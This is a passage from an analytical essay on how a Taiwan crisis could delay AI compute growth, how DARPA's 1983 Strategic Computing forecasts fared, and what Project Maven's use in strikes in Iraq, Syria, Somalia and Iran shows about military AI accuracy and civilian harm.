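Much of the concern about a date goes back to 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then the top American commander in the region, told lawmakers that China could try to take Taiwan "in the next six years". People began to call this period the Davidson window, according to Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat*. American officials also believe President Xi Jinping ordered his forces to be ready by 2027 to take the island, though China has never publicly confirmed such an order. In late 2025 the Pentagon said China was preparing "to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027", as Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* reports.

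These statements concern what China's forces could do. A government that orders its army to be ready to invade by a certain year may still not invade for decades. ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates America's intelligence agencies, published the agencies' annual threat assessment on 18 March. They assess that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no "fixed timeline for achieving unification". The report lists military readiness as one consideration for Beijing, alongside Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that this assessment contradicts a widespread reading of what a former CIA director had said about 2027.

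By 1 October some American officials had gone further, telling Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was "increasingly unlikely" (The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, 2026). They gave two main reasons. An anti-corruption campaign has left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs China's armed forces, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's election in 2028. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again, one official said, "2028 becomes pretty sporty". This moves much of the risk to AI forecasts into 2028 and 2029, when many of their target dates fall.

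Readiness still matters, because a prepared army can act soon after its leaders change their minds. Brent Sadler, a retired US Navy captain, told Fox News that intentions "can change in a New York second". The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, objects that the public assessment analyses only an invasion. This gap is important because a blockade could also cut off the chip supply.

Expert opinion is less reassuring than the official assessments. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 79 former US officials and China specialists. Of these, 41% thought the risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years had risen over the past year, 24% thought it had fallen and 35% saw no change. Only 13% believed that the purges had damaged China's forces enough to prevent a significant use of force within two years.

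These answers give a direction but no probability. Forecasters have to get probabilities from sites such as Metaculus, which has one question about invasion, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022), and another about a blockade. The essay on war timelines also quotes odds from Manifold, a market where people bet play money. The essay gives Xi's age as 72, so the odds it quotes date from between June 2025 and June 2026.

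| Event | Source | Date of the odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Full-scale invasion" by 2028 | Metaculus | July 2025 | 20% |
| "Full-scale invasion" by 2030 | Metaculus | July 2025 | 30% |
| "Full-scale invasion" by 2035 | Metaculus | July 2025 | 41% |
| "Full-scale blockade" before 2030 | Metaculus, 86 forecasters | October 2025 | 40% |
| "Full-scale blockade" before 2035 | Metaculus, 86 forecasters | October 2025 | 70% |
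| China controls at least half of Taiwan before 2030 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 13% |
| Invasion by the end of 2027 | Manifold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 22% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Manifold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 37% |

All these forecasts predate the officials' remarks of October 2026, and the odds for 2027 and 2028 now look too high. The essay's author already thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it. The odds for later years may have changed less, since the officials described the risk as postponed. The forecasters give invasion by 2030 about twice the probability of Chinese control of half the island, so they seem to expect many invasions to fail, though even a failed invasion could destroy the fabs.

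### A simple model of the delay

Suppose the world's installed AI compute stands at 100 units and grows 2.3-fold a year. This growth rate is an assumption, as are the other rates in the model. In a normal year manufacturers add 130 units and the stock reaches 230. If a crisis removes 90% of the additions for one year, they add only 13, and the stock reaches 113. Once growth resumes at the old rate, the time needed to get from 113 to 230 is

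log(230/113) / log(2.3) ≈ 0.85 years,

or about 10 months. The stock then stays 10 months behind where it would have been.

Better algorithms shorten the delay. This calculation assumes that they triple what developers get from a unit of compute each year, close to the estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months. Effective compute, the compute stock multiplied by this efficiency, then normally grows 6.9-fold a year. The crisis leaves it short by the same factor as before, but the faster growth closes the gap in about 4 months.

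This assumes the fabs survive and return to full production after a year. If a war destroyed them, additions might stay at about 13 units a year until companies built replacements elsewhere.

| Time until growth resumes | Stock without a crisis | Stock with a crisis | Delay in compute | Delay in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 230 | 113 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 20 months | 401 | 122 | 17 months | 7 months |
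| 3 years | 1,217 | 139 | 31 months | 13 months |
| 5 years | 6,436 | 165 | 53 months | 23 months |

The last column is probably too optimistic, especially in the lower rows, because a long chip shortage would also slow research on algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency only doubled during a one-year crisis, the delay in effective compute would be about 7 months instead of 4. Chips also wear out. If a tenth of the installed stock failed each year, a one-year crisis would delay compute by about 11 months instead of about 10.

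Money could run short as well. Chatham House cites a Bloomberg forecast that a blockade would cut world output by 5% and a war between the United States and China would cut it by nearly 10%. Semafor cites a Rhodium Group estimate that a blockade would cause $2 trillion in losses, less than half of what Bloomberg's figure implies, so these numbers are rough. Any of these losses might lead investors to stop paying for new data centres, and growth in computing power would then stay below its old rate even after chip supplies recovered.

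Other adjustments would shorten the wait. The biggest developers could keep enlarging their training runs for a while by taking chips from other uses. A government at war might also take over commercial data centres. Its armed forces could then have more compute than before the crisis, even though the world's total had stopped growing.

### How long recovery would take

Published estimates of the recovery time range from under two years to decades. The essay on war timelines cites one report's estimate that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction from another discussion that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Chatham House expects that building alternative sources would take decades.

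The estimates differ partly because catching up with TSMC's technology is a narrower task than replacing its output. The 20-month estimate seems plausible only if rivals can adapt factories they already have, because a new fab takes longer than that to build. The 15-year estimate makes more sense if a war also destroys or scatters the suppliers and engineers that a new fab needs. Taiwan's chip industry has more than 300 companies, according to the Stimson Center, and they cover every step from design to testing.

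The three-year row of the table therefore seems a reasonable middle case for destroyed fabs, and it shows a delay in effective compute of about a year. Extending the table to the 15-year estimate wouldn't give a reliable delay, because we can't assume that efficiency would triple every year for that long with hardly any new chips.

### Whether the United States or China would gain

A Taiwan crisis would hurt both the United States and China, and it is unclear which it would hurt more. The United States depends heavily on Taiwan, but China gets much of its compute from there too. In a war, Washington would almost certainly stop selling China chips and crack down harder on smuggling, some of which runs through Taiwan. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and that 74 of the servers had reached China.

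The United States would also keep TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel could make, while Chinese fabs would probably keep running unless someone bombed them. The effect on the American lead depends largely on how fast each country could add compute. Suppose American developers have 100 units of compute and Chinese developers have 20. If each country adds 13 units a year for three years, the American lead shrinks from 5 times to 2.4 times. If the United States adds 13 units a year but China adds only 2.6, the lead stays at 5 times. So a crisis could help China narrow the gap, but China would overtake the United States within those three years only if its factories produced far more than America's remaining suppliers.

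In a long war, China's strength in drones and simpler chips would leave it better placed in weapons than in frontier models.

China might gain most from a crisis that ended in a deal. The essay points out that Beijing could use a blockade, or the seizure of an outlying island, to demand looser export controls or access to TSMC's production. American leaders who didn't expect much from AI might agree. The crisis would then speed up the arrival of advanced Chinese military AI rather than delay it.

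### Whether AI forecasts allow for the shock

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* observes that most AI forecasts treat a war over Taiwan as a result of AI progress. In *AI 2027*, China considers an invasion or a blockade because the United States has more compute. In another scenario, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, after American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The AI Futures Project's main forecasts, which are meant to take everything into account, don't mention a possible conflict. But China's reasons for wanting Taiwan long predate AI, and it could act on them before the Chinese or American government pays much attention to advanced AI.

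It can be reasonable to leave such shocks out of a model, provided the forecaster says so. The omission matters less for someone who expects powerful AI in 2027 than for someone who expects it later, because a later date leaves more years in which a crisis could happen first.

A forecaster can include the shock by averaging the forecasts with and without a crisis, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose a military planning system has a 50% chance of being reliable by the end of 2030, assuming no crisis. If the chance of a serious crisis before then is 30%, and a crisis would cut the system's chance to 25%, the overall figure is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 25%, or 42.5%. The central forecast moves only a little, but very late dates become much more likely, which matters to a planner who needs a system by a fixed year.

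### Whether chips protect Taiwan

Many people believe that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island, an idea known as the silicon shield. The Stimson Center argues that this need gives the United States a strong interest in Taiwan's security. Investors argue that China would not attack soon because losing Taiwan would wreck the world economy, including China's own. Chatham House considers Xi and his colleagues less inclined to gamble than Russia's leaders. Ely Ratner, a former Pentagon official, told Semafor that Xi is waiting and believes time is on his side.

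Sceptics reply that dependence also gives China something to threaten. If the American economy can't do without Taiwan's chips, a blockade puts pressure on Washington as well as Taipei, and China could offer to restart shipments in return for concessions. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution, a US research centre, writes in Mint that China could cause far wider financial pain this way than Iran can in the Gulf. Investors once thought the closure of Hormuz unlikely too. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the shield may also be dangerous for the United States.

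Nobody can observe an attack that chips prevented, so neither side can prove its case. But the shield probably works better against an invasion than against a quarantine. An invasion could destroy the chip supply for everyone, China included, while China can begin a quarantine gradually, exempt whatever it needs and stop if the response is too strong. The threat of American intervention also looks weaker against a quarantine. In an earlier survey by Lin, Hart and colleagues, American and Taiwanese experts were both confident that the United States would intervene against a blockade or an invasion, but less confident that it would intervene against a quarantine.

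### How far new plants abroad reduce the risk before 2030

Building fabs elsewhere could weaken Taiwan's protection before it secures the chip supply. The Stimson Center reports that Washington's forceful campaign to move production has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. People in Taiwan fear that Americans will be less willing to defend the island if they depend less on its chips. The centre itself is more hopeful, because the $250 billion that Taiwanese companies agreed in January 2026 to invest in American chip and AI industries could strengthen America's interest in Taiwan's safety. More foreign production would also reduce the share of the chip supply that China could threaten.

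The new plants would make only a modest difference to supply by 2030, since most of those planned for Arizona won't produce much before then. In the model, if new plants raise the share of additions that survives a crisis from 10% to 30%, the delay in compute falls from about 10 months to 7 for a one-year crisis, and from 31 months to 25 for a three-year one. This assumes that packaging and memory outside Taiwan keep up.

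## Earlier promises and how forecasts of military technology turned out

Military AI may not arrive on the promised date even if Taiwan's chip factories keep running and computers keep getting faster. DARPA learned this between 1983 and 1993 from its Strategic Computing programme, which set targets for three military systems and relied on much faster computers to reach them. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, puts its cost at just over $1 billion. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before Roland and Shiman had finished, and it never gave them full access to its records.

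### What DARPA promised in 1983

Japan had recently announced a national programme to build intelligent computers, and Congress was alarmed. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He wanted to fund all three without promising particular products, because he thought nobody could schedule research that way. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on products, since generals and members of Congress were unlikely to pay for a "technology base" they couldn't picture. The final plan had three applications, one for each military service, and timelines that ran to 1993. The dates therefore came partly from the need to win funding for the programme, although the plan included a warning not to treat the timelines as a fixed schedule.

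All three applications relied on expert systems, the rule-based AI that Parnas distrusted. A typical rule might be "if fuel pressure drops while the pump is running, suspect a stuck valve". Engineers measured a system's size by its number of rules and its speed by the rules it applied per second. In 1983 a typical system had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

The table compares the plan's targets with the results, which come from Roland and Shiman and from the Good Science Project's history of the three applications.

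| Application | Task in the 1983 plan | Computing thought necessary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle (Army) | Scout 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h and report back | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second; 10–100 billion instructions a second for vision | Averaged 14 km/h on a road in November 1987, with a top speed of 20 km/h |
| Pilot's Associate (Air Force) | Help a pilot plan missions, judge threats and monitor the aircraft | Roughly 100 times the 1983 speed for monitoring alone; expert systems at five times real time by 1993 | Ran at one-sixth of real time in a March 1988 simulation; never entered service |
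| Battle Management (Navy) | Assess enemy forces, propose and simulate strikes, write the operations plan | 20,000 rules; 10 billion instructions a second, plus 1 billion to understand English | Cut some planning jobs from 15 hours to 90 minutes by 1987; the fleet used parts of it regularly |

Computers of the time ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second, so the land vehicle's vision needed a machine about 250 to 3,300 times as fast. Reaching that speed in ten years required roughly 1.7- to 2.3-fold growth each year. That is slower than the four- to sixfold yearly growth in training compute that today's forecasters project into the future.

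DARPA got much of the speed it wanted. By 1988 the Connection Machine, a DARPA-funded parallel computer (one with many processors working at once), sustained 2 to 10 billion floating-point operations a second on large problems. The best results were near the bottom of the range for vision, though that range was in instructions, which aren't quite the same as floating-point operations. Roland and Shiman judge that the work on parallel computers went far beyond what planners had expected, while the AI researchers were still struggling to reach their 1983 goals. Size was still a problem, because the plan called for a computer of at most 15 cubic feet inside the vehicle, and the Army could only put a Connection Machine on a trailer.

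### Why the land vehicle fell short

In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the land vehicle followed about a kilometre of paved road in just under 18 minutes. Its software looked for the edges of the road in images from a video camera, estimated the centre line and plotted a path along it. The vehicle moved faster than its computers could process the images, so when a new image was missing or looked unreliable, it steered by a stored model of the road.

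The vehicle made errors when the scene changed slightly, such as when the low autumn sun glittered on pebbles in the road, trees cast shadows, or trucks tracked dirt onto the tarmac. Researchers at the University of Maryland wrote three programs. The first was fast but assumed the ground was flat, the second could handle hills but not curves, and the third could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

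A faster computer would have helped with that last program, but Roland and Shiman found that vision gained less from extra computing power than any other branch of AI in the programme. Computers could take in the images, but nobody had algorithms that could interpret them as quickly and accurately as a person can.

Pressure to stage demonstrations made things worse. Clint Kelly, who managed the vehicle project, asked vision researchers what milestones were reasonable. He thought their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". When they objected, he settled for milestones they still considered too hard. DARPA then added extra demonstrations and invited the press. The vehicle's builder, Martin Marietta, ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one of them, which left little time to try new methods. One contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on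 roads, and the company couldn't even test it in a car park.

The vehicle met its speed targets in these demonstrations but fell far short of the 1983 goal. A forecaster who tracked only the milestones would have thought the project was on schedule. Takeo Kanade, a leading vision researcher, told DARPA in late 1987 that it was "too much demo-driven".

Integration was also difficult. DARPA hired Martin Marietta in August 1984 but was still signing up vision laboratories in 1986. Martin Marietta's computers didn't run the operating system that the universities used, so researchers had to convert their programs before they could test them on the vehicle.

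In the summer of 1987, DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle chose its own route across open country and drove around bushes, gullies and rocks. DARPA cancelled the project the following April. The Army had no requirement for a robotic scout, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. The project missed its goal mainly because its algorithms were weak, but the lack of a customer probably explains why DARPA gave up so soon after its best result.

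### Two systems that had customers

The Air Force wanted a Pilot's Associate. In the 1988 simulation, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight, but its managers weren't worried because they expected to move it to parallel computers in about 1990.

Other problems were harder to solve with a faster machine. The design combined several expert systems, each with its own objective, and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers reduced the conflicts with a model of what the pilot was trying to do, but the software still couldn't recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft. In 1991 two of the Air Force officers in charge wrote that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design".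 They also lacked good ways to check that such a system was correct. So the Pilot's Associate failed mainly because of its algorithms and the difficulty of combining them.

Battle Management went much better. Developers installed a test version near the operations centre at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data that the headquarters received. Naval officers used it and told the developers what to change. When the software proved useful, it was already installed at the headquarters and running on real data.

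The Navy got this benefit by 1987, a year before the Connection Machine reached the planned speeds. The software took over narrower jobs than DARPA had promised, and these probably needed much less computing. Roland and Shiman describe two of the headquarters system's five planned parts as fully operational by the late 1980s. One monitored the readiness of ships, and the other compared the strength of opposing forces. They do not describe the part meant to help develop strategy for a whole theatre of war as fully operational by then.

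### Successes that the plan did not promise

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), perhaps the programme's best-known military success, was not in the 1983 plan. It helped planners move an army overseas, which involves choosing ships and aircraft, deciding how to load them and finding bottlenecks along the route. Even skilled staff took days or weeks to do this by hand. DART used expert systems to do it in hours, and it could produce more than one plan. In 1990 the US military used it to plan the move of VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf, ahead of the 1991 Gulf War.

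DART was one of a few modest projects that DARPA's computing office took on after Barry Boehm became its director in late 1989. Roland and Shiman think these projects were more realistic than the original three because Boehm chose them with AI's known limits in mind. DART suggests that a programme with poor forecasts can still produce useful military AI, though not in the form or at the time forecast.

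Navlab, a test van built by Carnegie Mellon University, was a more important successor to the land vehicle. Its team had no yearly speed targets, so the team could try slow or risky methods. In 1988 a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, trained a small neural network on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. The network steered about as well as the programs his colleagues had designed by hand. By 1990 it was ready for a motorway, and in 1995 a Navlab vehicle with a later system drove itself 98% of the way from Washington to San Diego.

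The journey is more than 4,000 km, so the other 2% is over 80 km. Among other things, the system could not handle new asphalt in Kansas at night, without painted lines. Even today's driverless cars, such as Waymo's, are not scout vehicles that cross 50 km of open country at 60 km/h.

The 1983 forecast was therefore too early in predicting that machines would drive themselves, and wrong about how they would learn to do it. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, saw part of the problem at the time. He thought AI was possible in principle, but he compared DARPA's approach to trying to reach the moon by rowing, where adding rowers would not help. The difference between a wrong forecast and an early one would have mattered little to an army that had planned to have robotic scouts in 1993.

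### How often long-range forecasts come true

Measuring how often forecasts of military technology fail requires collecting a set of forecasts without regard to how they turned out and scoring them all, because a single programme is only one case. Kott and Perconti (2018) did this in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* for predictions about 2020 published in the 1990s.

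Kott and Perconti found five sources with enough technical detail: a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an Army study group, a thriller by an Army intelligence officer, and a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, which supplied the most predictions. They turned these into 81 short statements, such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided". They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air systems, and anything too vague to judge. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a technology that a forecaster had called possible by 2020 became one that would be available by then.

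Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each one. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled on a score, giving more weight to the experts who knew the field best. A forecast was entirely true, even if the system didn't work in combat, as long as by 2020 any country had built a complete version and qualified it in tests, a company was selling one, or someone was using one, even experimentally.

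The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements were at least half true. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of technology:

- **Information.** The 38 statements about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control averaged 0.87.
- **Physical effects.** The 43 statements about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The worst group, weapons fired at targets in direct view, averaged 0.50. It included predictions about lasers and electromagnetic guns.

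The gap between the two groups is statistically significant, and it matches an earlier audit that Kott and Perconti cite. Richard Albright examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and found that about 80% of those on computers and communications had come true, compared with less than half in other fields. He explained that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This is good evidence for the scaling side, because people made accurate long-range forecasts from trends in computing.

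But these audits mostly measured whether a technology existed. One of the 81 statements was that an unmanned ground vehicle would serve as a scout, the same job as DARPA's land vehicle. Seven of the nine experts who judged the statement called it entirely true. An experimental vehicle in any army was enough to satisfy it, and the wording didn't clearly rule out a remote driver. The same idea can therefore count as a failure for DARPA in 1993 and a success for the forecasters of the 1990s, even if no army has a scout it can rely on.

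Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the technology arrived within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, a standard closer to what a dated forecast claims. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2020, this means between 2014 and 2026, while Kott and Perconti would also have accepted an arrival in 2001. Only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% of those over shorter periods. The two studies covered different forecasts, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference from 76%, but it probably explains much of it.

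Kott and Perconti's figure has other weaknesses. They published it in 2018, two years before the date in the forecasts, so some systems may have arrived after the experts scored them. They did not count important technologies that nobody predicted, which they call perhaps the study's most serious limitation. A similar audit of DARPA's 1983 plan would overlook DART. Kott was chief scientist and Perconti was director of the Army Research Laboratory, which had a stake in showing that long-range research planning works. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a summary for NATO, Kott and Perconti (2025) still describe the accuracy as "76% or better", depending on the definition.

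### What past failures say about present promises

People remember past forecasts selectively. Critics of dated AI forecasts often cite failures such as Strategic Computing and the Strategic Defense Initiative, and they are more likely to mention the land vehicle than the Navy's planning software. DARPA has the opposite bias. Roland and Shiman observe that its directors leave Strategic Computing out when they list the agency's successes for Congress. An audit that chooses its forecasts before scoring them avoids both biases, and Kott and Perconti found forecasts to be much more accurate than the famous failures would suggest.

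A stronger objection is that the AI of the 1980s was a different technology. On a computer ten times as fast, an expert system applied the same rules ten times as quickly, but people still had to write any new ones. A trained model, by contrast, can improve when its developers add compute and data. In 1983 DARPA estimated how many instructions per second computer vision would need, but it was guessing that vision would work at that speed.

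Strategic Computing itself provides some support for this objection. Its speech recognition research had the same agency, the same budget crises and many of the same new computers as its vision research, and it made steady progress. By late 1989, one system could recognise 1,000 words from any speaker with 94% accuracy at close to normal speed. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA never had to lower its goal of about 10,000 words. Much of the work behind this progress used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Faster computers therefore helped speech recognition, which learned from data, much more than they helped hand-designed vision.

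The comparison is imperfect. Speech is an easier problem in some ways, since people can agree on which words someone said and the speaker usually wants the computer to understand. The promoters of 1983 were also relying on expert systems as well as speed, and believed these systems had removed the obstacle that held back earlier AI. Supporters of scaling now believe the same of trained models. They have better evidence, but it comes mostly from tasks without an enemy.

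Better algorithms wouldn't have solved the programme's other problems. The Army would still have had no use for the land vehicle, and Martin Marietta would still have spent months preparing for each demonstration. Hegseth's six-month deadline for first demonstrations could tempt today's contractors to make the same mistake. The history of Strategic Computing is therefore a better guide to how long armed forces take to get a usable system than to what trained models will be able to do.

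A forecaster can combine the base rate with newer evidence. Suppose someone predicts in late 2026 that a certain kind of targeting AI will arrive in the middle of 2031. By the standard of Fye and colleagues, the forecast succeeds if the system arrives between early 2030 and late 2032, and about 38% of forecasts over such periods have succeeded. If the recent growth in time horizons is three times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, the probability rises to about 65%. If the system then has a 60% chance of being reliable enough for combat, the probability of a reliable system on time is about 39%.

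The factor of three is only an illustration, and the two sides disagree about its size. A scaling maximalist might use ten, which raises the estimate from 65% to 86%. Someone who thinks software tests reveal almost nothing about war would use a factor close to one and stay near 38%, before allowing for reliability.

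## Systems declared ready since 2017 and what they did in use

Armed forces have already used trained models in war, and the results give forecasters better evidence than software tests do. In 2017, the Pentagon began promising such models by set dates. Their results are hard to compare because officials usually report how many targets or hours of work a system handles, but seldom how often it is wrong.

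### Project Maven's first deadline

In July 2017 the Pentagon announced that Project Maven would put algorithms in a war zone by the end of the year. The algorithms were meant to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch.

The Project Maven team met its deadline. The software reached Iraq, Syria and Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the same book, calls Maven arguably the US military's most significant AI project so far.

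The software was delivered on time, but Defense One reported that December that it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days of working on video from a small drone in the Middle East. After just over a week and several updates, it was correct about 80% of the time, which supports the argument that quick retraining can fix many errors.

In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%. In snow, Maven's figure fell to 30% or less. Maven's 2017 figure was also 60%, but it covered several kinds of object rather than just tanks, so the two figures don't show that Maven failed to improve. Both predate the frontier model that Maven uses today, so neither measures its current performance.

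A tool that is worse than people can still help them. If the soldiers and Maven made their mistakes independently, one or the other would recognise about 94% of the tanks. The real gain is probably smaller, because smoke or netting that hides a tank from a soldier often hides it from the software too. The gain disappears if soldiers stop looking for themselves and rely on the software.

### A vehicle that only Maven noticed

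In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

A 35-year-old farm worker called Barakat and two friends were in the vehicle. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that they had finished work at an olive press and were driving him home. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

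Maven succeeded at object recognition here, because it found a real vehicle that analysts had overlooked. But recognising a vehicle doesn't reveal who is inside or where they are going. Accuracy at spotting objects is therefore weak evidence that the resulting attacks hit the right people, and better detection can force a commander to make more hurried decisions about whom to attack.

Outsiders often can't find out whether AI had any part in a mistaken strike. In February 2024 American aircraft attacked 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Maven had helped identify the targets. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* calls this probably the US military's first public statement about AI in individual strikes.

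One American strike killed a student, Abdul-Rahman. When Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, asked about his case, Central Command said it had no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting. Its spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether his was one of the strikes Moore had described. A military can't calculate an error rate for strikes that used AI unless it records which ones did.

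### Speed in the war with Iran

Google, Maven's first big technology partner, left the project in 2018 after protests over its role. Palantir replaced it and built the Maven Smart System, which combines information from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on one screen. The system later gained a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude. These additions produced the increase that Steckler reports, from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with Claude.

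In the war with Iran, Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. That was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to an Airwars comparison cited in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, the United States and Israel said they had hit more targets in the first 100 hours than the American-led coalition against Islamic State had in its first six months.

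The claim about speed seems sound, but 5,000 targets a day is Maven's capacity, not its average. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days works out at about 340 a day, or 7% of that capacity. For most of the campaign, something else probably limited the pace, such as the number of aircraft and missiles or the time officers took to approve attacks, so faster software would have achieved little.

Producing targets faster also leaves less time to check each one unless the armed force adds staff. If an officer needs ten minutes to review a target properly, 100 targets a day take about 17 hours of review, which two officers can roughly cover. Reviewing 5,000 a day takes 833 hours, or more than 100 officers working eight-hour shifts. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets a fiftieth of the review time.

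None of these speed figures comes with an error rate, and even a rate of 1% would mean 130 mistaken targets among the 13,000.

Defenders of Maven can fairly say that speed has military value. If a missile launcher moves every two hours, a six-hour targeting process is too slow to catch it, but a ten-minute process might. The total number of targets, however, doesn't show how many were mobile and how many were buildings that would still have been there a week later. Steckler judges that the faster strikes brought no strategic success, and compares their number with the counts of sorties flown and bombs dropped in Vietnam, which were notoriously poor measures of success.

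### What is known about the Minab school strike

Early in the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. Newswav reported that, according to the authorities, the attack killed more than 165 people, most of them students. This toll dates from the first weeks of the war and comes only from the authorities, so later or independent counts could differ.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Air Force Times cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

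A preliminary Central Command assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that the school building had been converted to civilian use, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The article also says that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed human error. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target.

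The outdated map is therefore the best-supported cause. It is unclear whether software proposed the school as a target, ranked a target that people had already entered, or had no real influence. Both accounts may be right, since people may have failed to update the map and a program may then have passed on their mistake by building a target list from it.

An analyst working without AI could have made the same mistake from the same map. A slower process might have left time to look the building up, although analysts also miss things when they have time. A model that searched the internet for every proposed target could have found the school's website in seconds. The Minab strike is therefore weak evidence that AI misidentifies targets, and better evidence that an armed force with a very fast targeting system can still fail to check its records of a target before striking it.

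### Airwars's study of Somalia

On 18 November 2026 Airwars published Shabibi's study of Maven's early use in Somalia, in partnership with the news site The Intercept. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. Maven's developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, which should have made the country a fairly favourable place to use it. But Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating Maven, told Manson that the war there was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known ones in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan.

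The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven's algorithms aided, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't. Outsiders can only compare the periods before and after the software arrived in December 2017, which can show that harm rose but not why.

Looser targeting rules are a strong rival explanation. In 2017, before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared large parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Nation's *Death From Above* explains that American forces could then attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas earlier rules also required that the person threaten the United States. Officials also had to complete fewer checks before an attack. The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting rules in his first term, and that counts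 of civilian casualties also rose across other American war zones.

To separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules, analysts would at least have to look at harm per strike. Suppose 15 strikes a year killed 6 civilians before the change, and 45 strikes a year killed 18 afterwards. Total deaths tripled, but deaths per strike stayed the same. If the 45 strikes killed 27 civilians instead, deaths per strike rose by 50%, although the looser rules could still be the reason. Looking at harm per strike could also hide part of Maven's effect, because software that finds more targets may contribute to the increase in strikes.

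Sources also disagree on the counts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from American actions at 91 to 167 since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five. In 2019 Amnesty found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, while US Africa Command maintained that its air strikes had killed no civilians. If investigators looked harder at Somalia in some years than in others, better counting could explain part of any rise in recorded deaths.

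These problems also weaken the milder finding that Maven did not reduce harm. The software might have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more, so the total still rose. The study does undercut any official claim that AI has visibly made American strikes safer, since the public record contains no sign of it. An independent reviewer could settle far more with a list of the strikes that Maven aided, which the Pentagon could provide without making it public.

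### Replicator's thousands

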